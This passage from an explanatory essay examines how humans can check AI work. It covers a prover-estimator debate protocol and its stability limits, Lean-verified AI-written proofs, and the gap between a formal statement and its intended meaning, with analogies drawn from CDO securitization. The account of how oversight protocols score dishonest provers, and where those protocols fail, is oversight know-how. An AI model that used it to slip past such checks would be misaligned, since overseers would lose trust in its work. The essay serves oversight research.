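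The prover gains points when it correctly says whether a probability is too high or too low, and gains more when the error is larger. Suppose it makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the answer, since it knows that one claim is false. The prover can pick a claim that is probably true and say that 90% is too low, but even if the claim is true, the error is only ten percentage points. If the prover then splits that claim into ten smaller ones, the next error is about one percentage point, so it gains very little.

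The main theorem covers both honest and dishonest provers. Let *d* be the number of levels in the breakdown of the question, and let *ρ* measure how sensitive the answer is to errors in the smaller claims. Under the theorem's assumptions, an honest prover can score an average of at least

1 / *ρ*^(*d* + 1)

on almost every question, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator can keep the average score to no more than that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin *η*. If *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 3, an honest prover can score at least 1/256. A prover that is right only 60% of the time can be held to 60% of that, plus the margin. A developer could therefore use the score to tell whether training had worked.

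The guarantee for honest provers requires that the prover can answer all the smaller questions correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the answer has at most a probability *ρε* of changing, even if the errors are correlated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. If there are 300 studies, 200 are favourable, and about 50 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That is a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4. In a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, one wrong step invalidates the proof, so *ρ* is 1,000.

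If the only available argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat it even when it is correct. The protocol therefore rejects some good work to avoid accepting bad work. This seems reasonable for arguments that rest on uncertain judgments, but it excludes a lot of ordinary mathematics and some software, where one wrong line can change the result.

Computing power is another limit. The estimator needs only moderately more of it than the prover in the theoretical sense, but the bound on its effort grows with *q* · 2^(3*q*) / *η*², where *q* is the number of claims in each round and *η* is the margin. Going from two claims to ten multiplies *q* · 2^(3*q*) by about 84 million. The margin also has to be small compared with the honest prover's score, and a margin of a tenth of 1/256 multiplies the bound by about 6.6 million. These are upper bounds with constants left out, so a practical system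 might need much less computing power, but they do not show that the method would be practical.

An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem. Its first readers could miss the error, even though the proof was about how to check difficult arguments. Three of the researchers found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version of the paper.

Experiments lag behind the theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which debate sometimes helped judges, mostly language models, answer standard test questions more accurately. Those studies used other forms of debate, so they don't show whether models can learn the estimator's role or whether real tasks are stable enough for it.

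### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs avoid this problem when they come in a form that a computer can check. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that some problems with many simultaneous constraints are extremely hard even when a poor approximation would do, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) puts it. In one version, even if some solution satisfies 99% of a list of equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard.

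Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent several weeks studying the proof with other leading experts and an AI model. In a lecture announcement that Aaronson reproduces, she warns that OpenAI's text is not especially readable for human mathematicians. The lecture lasted three hours and still did not reach one of the main parts of the argument.

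OpenAI had also released the proof in Lean, so nobody had to wait for the lecture to know it was correct. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can check whether each step follows from earlier ones. This check does not require understanding why the proof works, and the result does not depend on who wrote it. If even one of a million steps is wrong, the program rejects the proof.

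An author can prepare the evidence for its own work when a proof checker tests that evidence. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier set of results in which one model found the arguments and then wrote the Lean versions. A bank that reviewed its own loans would have been less credible than Clayton, but the Lean checker will reject a false proof regardless of who wrote it. Finding all ten arguments would have cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's prices, so producing such work can be much cheaper than having experts understand it.

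People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose a company asks for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that returns an empty list every time meets that description. The proof would be valid, but the statement should also have required the output to contain all the original items.

Readers can also misunderstand a correctly stated theorem. In 2009, Aaronson and a colleague proposed another conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, which AI proved in 2026. Aaronson believed the proof before he understood it, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had read it. The result ruled out only one kind of quantum advantage, which Aaronson and most of his colleagues had not expected to exist. But one computer scientist announced online that it had ended hopes of quantum computers outperforming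 ordinary ones.

The same method works for software, though each proof again covers only the property it states. A proof that a program cannot crash on inputs up to a certain size would not show that the program's answers are correct or that larger inputs are safe. The buyer of a securitization faces a similar limit, because a deal can meet every official criterion for simplicity and its loans can still go wrong in ways the criteria do not cover.

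The SEC's proposal to have issuers file the waterfall as a Python program would also have let a computer do complicated work, but investors would still have had to judge the forecast they fed into it. Much of what people ask of AI likewise combines parts that a computer can check with parts that need judgment. A checker can confirm that a plan stays within its budget, for instance, but no one has a formal definition of a good plan.

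### How an AI system differs from a seller of CDOs

The seller in the tampering theorem knows which assets are bad and profits from hiding them. An AI system that writes faulty code may not know about the fault, and may be unable to find it when asked, for the same reason that its reviewer can't. Rules against conflicts of interest, or requirements that sellers keep part of the risk, are therefore a poor guide to handling this kind of error. They fit the system's developer better, because it has a commercial interest in the product and controls much of the evidence about it.

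Overseers can also rerun AI work. A company can give one task to several models, change a single instruction, or run the resulting program on thousands of inputs in an afternoon. A bank could not make the same mortgage again to see whether the borrower would default, and it might wait years to find out. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that for outside assessors, repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Repetition is good at exposing random mistakes, but it is less useful if every model makes the same mistake or if the fault appears only in conditions that the tests leave out.

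AI can also do much of the reading, since many copies of a model could split up the prospectuses behind a CDO-squared, even if they ran to the billion pages Haldane mistakenly estimated. The copies could also help an investor compare loan records and write the software for each waterfall, so a shortage of skilled analysts would be less of an obstacle than it was in 2006.

The documents investors received did not mention Paulson's role in Abacus, so reading them would not have revealed it. Reading would not solve the tampering problem either, because the buyer in that theorem already knows the contents of every pool. An AI system would have to discover a better search method to help the buyer.
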